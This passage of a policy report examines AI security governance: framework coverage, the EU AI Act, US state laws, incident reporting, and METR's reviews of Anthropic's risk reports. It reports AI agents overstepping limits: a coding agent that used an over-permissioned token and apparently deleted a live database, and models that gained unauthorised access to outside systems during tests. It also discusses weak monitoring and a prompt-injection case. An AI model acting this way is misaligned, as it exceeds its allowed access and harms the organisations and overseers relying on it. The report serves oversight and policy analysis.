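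A company could meet the logging requirement by collecting logs that nobody reads. The permissions rule is stronger. It would have ruled out a token with more permissions than it needed, like the one the coding agent found at PocketOS, if someone had applied the rule to tokens stored in unrelated files.

National standards bodies in Europe had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Adoption makes it a national standard but not a law. Estonia's standards body lists no directive or regulation for it, which suggests that following the standard does not yet give a company any formal presumption of complying with the EU AI Act.

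### The comparison of five frameworks

Salahuddin and colleagues rated how well five frameworks cover the ten causes of governance failure they had identified. The five were the two NIST frameworks, the two ISO standards and COBIT 2019, a guide to managing corporate IT. "Full" meant explicit controls or accountability structures, "Partial" meant general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "None" meant no relevant provision. Of the 50 ratings, six were Full, 23 Partial and 21 None.

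The researchers rated shadow AI "None" in all five frameworks because they found no requirement to keep a register of approved tools, detect unapproved ones or govern employees' use of them. If they are right, an organisation could follow all five and still not know which chatbots its staff use.

The frameworks' own texts support a weaker conclusion. CSF 2.0 calls for preventing unauthorised software from running and for monitoring how staff use technology. ISO/IEC 27001 has controls on acceptable use, cloud services and web filtering. The AI RMF calls for an inventory of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 for processes to ensure that people use AI responsibly. These provisions are general, and the one on unauthorised software does not cover a chatbot that runs in a browser. But the researchers defined "Partial" as general guidance that needs adapting. COBIT's rating is easier to defend, since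 they note that the framework assumes IT decisions pass through formal channels.

The paper also contains errors that cast doubt on its statement that the ratings were verified against each text. It credits the AI RMF with an "Explain function", but none of the framework's four functions has that name. Explaining a model is one task within the Measure function, so the Full rating for opaque decisions may be defensible even though the reason given for it is wrong. The paper cites GV.OC-04 as part of the AI RMF, but that provision belongs to CSF 2.0 and concerns services that outsiders depend on. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for providers and operators of AI, but the standard's stated scope also includes organisations that only use AI products. The paper also states that none of the five frameworks addresses the governance vacuum, although it rates all five Partial.

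Even after these corrections, none of the four frameworks checked here gives organisations a specific procedure for handling employees' unapproved AI tools. This gap matters because only about a third of the breached organisations in IBM's study had a finished AI policy of their own to make up for it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, so the article covers both training and runtime. A company that violates these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

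High-risk systems are either AI for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits, or AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A recruitment chatbot like Olivia could fall under Article 15 if an employer in the EU used it to filter applicants. The furniture shop's assistant would not, because answering questions about sofas is not a listed use.

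For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. National authorities can inspect the system later, but no outsider has to check its security beforehand. This saves money and avoids a queue at the testing bodies, but it leaves oversight weakest before the sale, when McHire's buyers most needed help.

The words "appropriate level" are also open to interpretation. Companies need technical standards that explain what is appropriate, and the European Commission argued for a delay partly because those standards weren't ready. As of December 2026, Article 15 doesn't yet bind anyone, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2, 2027 and those for regulated products to August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

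Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires security controls for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

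If Article 55 covers the supplier's model, the furniture shop benefits because the model should be harder to steal or alter. But the article doesn't cover the shop's refund tool, search index or chat logs. If the shop has customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more relevant. It requires organisations to secure personal data appropriately, whether or not they use AI, and to report most breaches of that data to a regulator within 72 hours. DeepSeek's exposed chats and McHire's applicant records are the sort of data it protects.

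### California and New York

Two US states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. Each company chooses its own controls, so the law mainly penalizes companies that don't follow their own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

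| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products | None in this article | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
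| New York | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York has the shorter standard deadline, but its law has not taken effect yet. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million, so publicity may well deter it more than the fine. A threshold based on computing power can also miss a capable model that its developer trained efficiently.

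### Which incidents must companies report?

Which security breaches a developer must report depends on how the rules define an incident. In California, stolen model weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer has no duty under this law to report a theft until someone is hurt or killed. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with Article 55, is stricter. A company that follows it reports a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

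These laws would not have covered most of the incidents described earlier. Vercel, PocketOS and McKinsey aren't frontier developers, so the duties for frontier developers didn't apply to them. Data protection and contract law may have required some of these companies to notify people, but those duties depend on whose data was exposed. If an agent deletes a company's own files, the company may have nothing to report.

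US agencies have tried to address some of this with voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include checking that monitors work, verifying containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent gets around its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. An agent that went looking for a token and deleted a live database would probably meet this definition, but EchoLeak wouldn't, because an attacker wrote the instructions.

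It is also unclear who should respond to AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most countries did better at setting up institutions than at verifying what companies did.

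In banking, an existing regulator can provide the outside check. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. It covers cybersecurity, suppliers, testing and internal audit, and includes a method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Bank examiners already have the authority to inspect a bank's records, so the OCC didn't need to wait for an AI law. A business such as a furniture shop has no such examiner, and sending one to every shop would cost more than it saved.

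### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) is unlikely. METR's October review covered that argument rather than Anthropic's security in general, but an outsider checking a company's access controls would face many of the same difficulties.

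In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026. They reached that conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Working safeguards may keep a system safe as it becomes more capable, but a conclusion based on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

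Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could not have discovered this.

The review relied solely on the internal report, so the reviewers could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not independently test the systems behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But the right to veto still weakens this kind of check, because when no review is published, the public can't tell whether none was written or Anthropic blocked it for being too critical.

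In November METR published a different assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen far more private data for this one, and this time Anthropic did redact. According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. That is much better than publishing nothing, but other experts can't check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusions. Their review would have been useful, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

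In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that decides alone whether it has crossed its own threshold has a conflict of interest.

Preparing for an outside check can uncover a security incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, staff found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and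 found no others of similar or worse severity.

The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. This looks like a governance failure, because Anthropic or its partner could have checked for internet access in a minute by trying to open a website from the test environment before starting. METR didn't find the fourth case itself, but its request for evidence made Anthropic look again at what it had. A company that expects no outside review has less reason to do that.

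### Do mandatory rules reduce breaches?

Supporters of mandatory rules argue that companies underinvest in security because other people bear much of the loss. For example, Paradox's applicants couldn't choose the password on its test account, and Vercel's customers couldn't change its Google settings. A fine makes the company pay for some of the harm, and a reporting duty lets customers protect themselves and other companies learn from the mistake. Rules also help a security officer who wants to delay a launch, because a legal requirement is a stronger argument than the officer's own unease.

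Critics reply that rules encourage paperwork, because a company facing a fine has reason to hire people who can prove compliance. Hiring them may take money and attention from the people who fix flaws. A fixed list of controls also goes out of date quickly when attackers change their methods every few months. Small firms can't spread the cost of compliance over many products as large firms can.

The AI laws are too new, or too far from taking effect, to settle the argument. Research on older cybersecurity rules offers some evidence for each side. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states with and without breach notification laws, which states adopted at different times. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Unlike IBM's study, it had a real comparison group. But the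 laws may have reduced identity theft by prompting people to cancel their cards, so the result doesn't show that companies suffered fewer breaches.

Studies of American hospitals give the critics some support. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues distinguished hospitals that adopted security technology in substance from those that adopted it symbolically, to look respectable. They found that buying more technology did not in itself reduce breaches, and that the benefit depended on how seriously the hospital adopted it. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson found that investments made before a breach were associated with fewer later failures, but that voluntary investments helped more than those required by regulation. Hospitals that invest voluntarily may also be better run, which would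 exaggerate the difference.

The two sides are partly discussing different rules. A duty to report a breach is hard to satisfy with paperwork alone, because the law requires the report itself, but a duty to have "appropriate" security is much easier to satisfy that way. Concrete requirements fall in between. An inspector can check in minutes whether a database can be accessed without a password, and a rule against such databases would have stayed relevant for the past 20 years. The hospital findings are therefore a better argument against vague duties and document checks than against mandatory rules in general.

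On this reasoning, the reporting duties in the AI laws will probably be more useful than the general security duties, at least until technical standards specify what the security duties require. But the laws would have to define incidents more broadly to cover the ordinary losses at companies like Vercel and PocketOS.

The delay in Europe gives researchers a chance to study the effect of Article 15, which will apply to recruitment and credit systems eight months before it applies to medical devices and other regulated products. They could compare security incidents in the two groups before and after December 2027, though the groups differ in many other ways and eight months is a short time. They would need to start counting incidents in both groups before the first deadline. They would also need to test a sample of the systems, because a new reporting duty can raise the number of known incidents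 even as the actual number falls.
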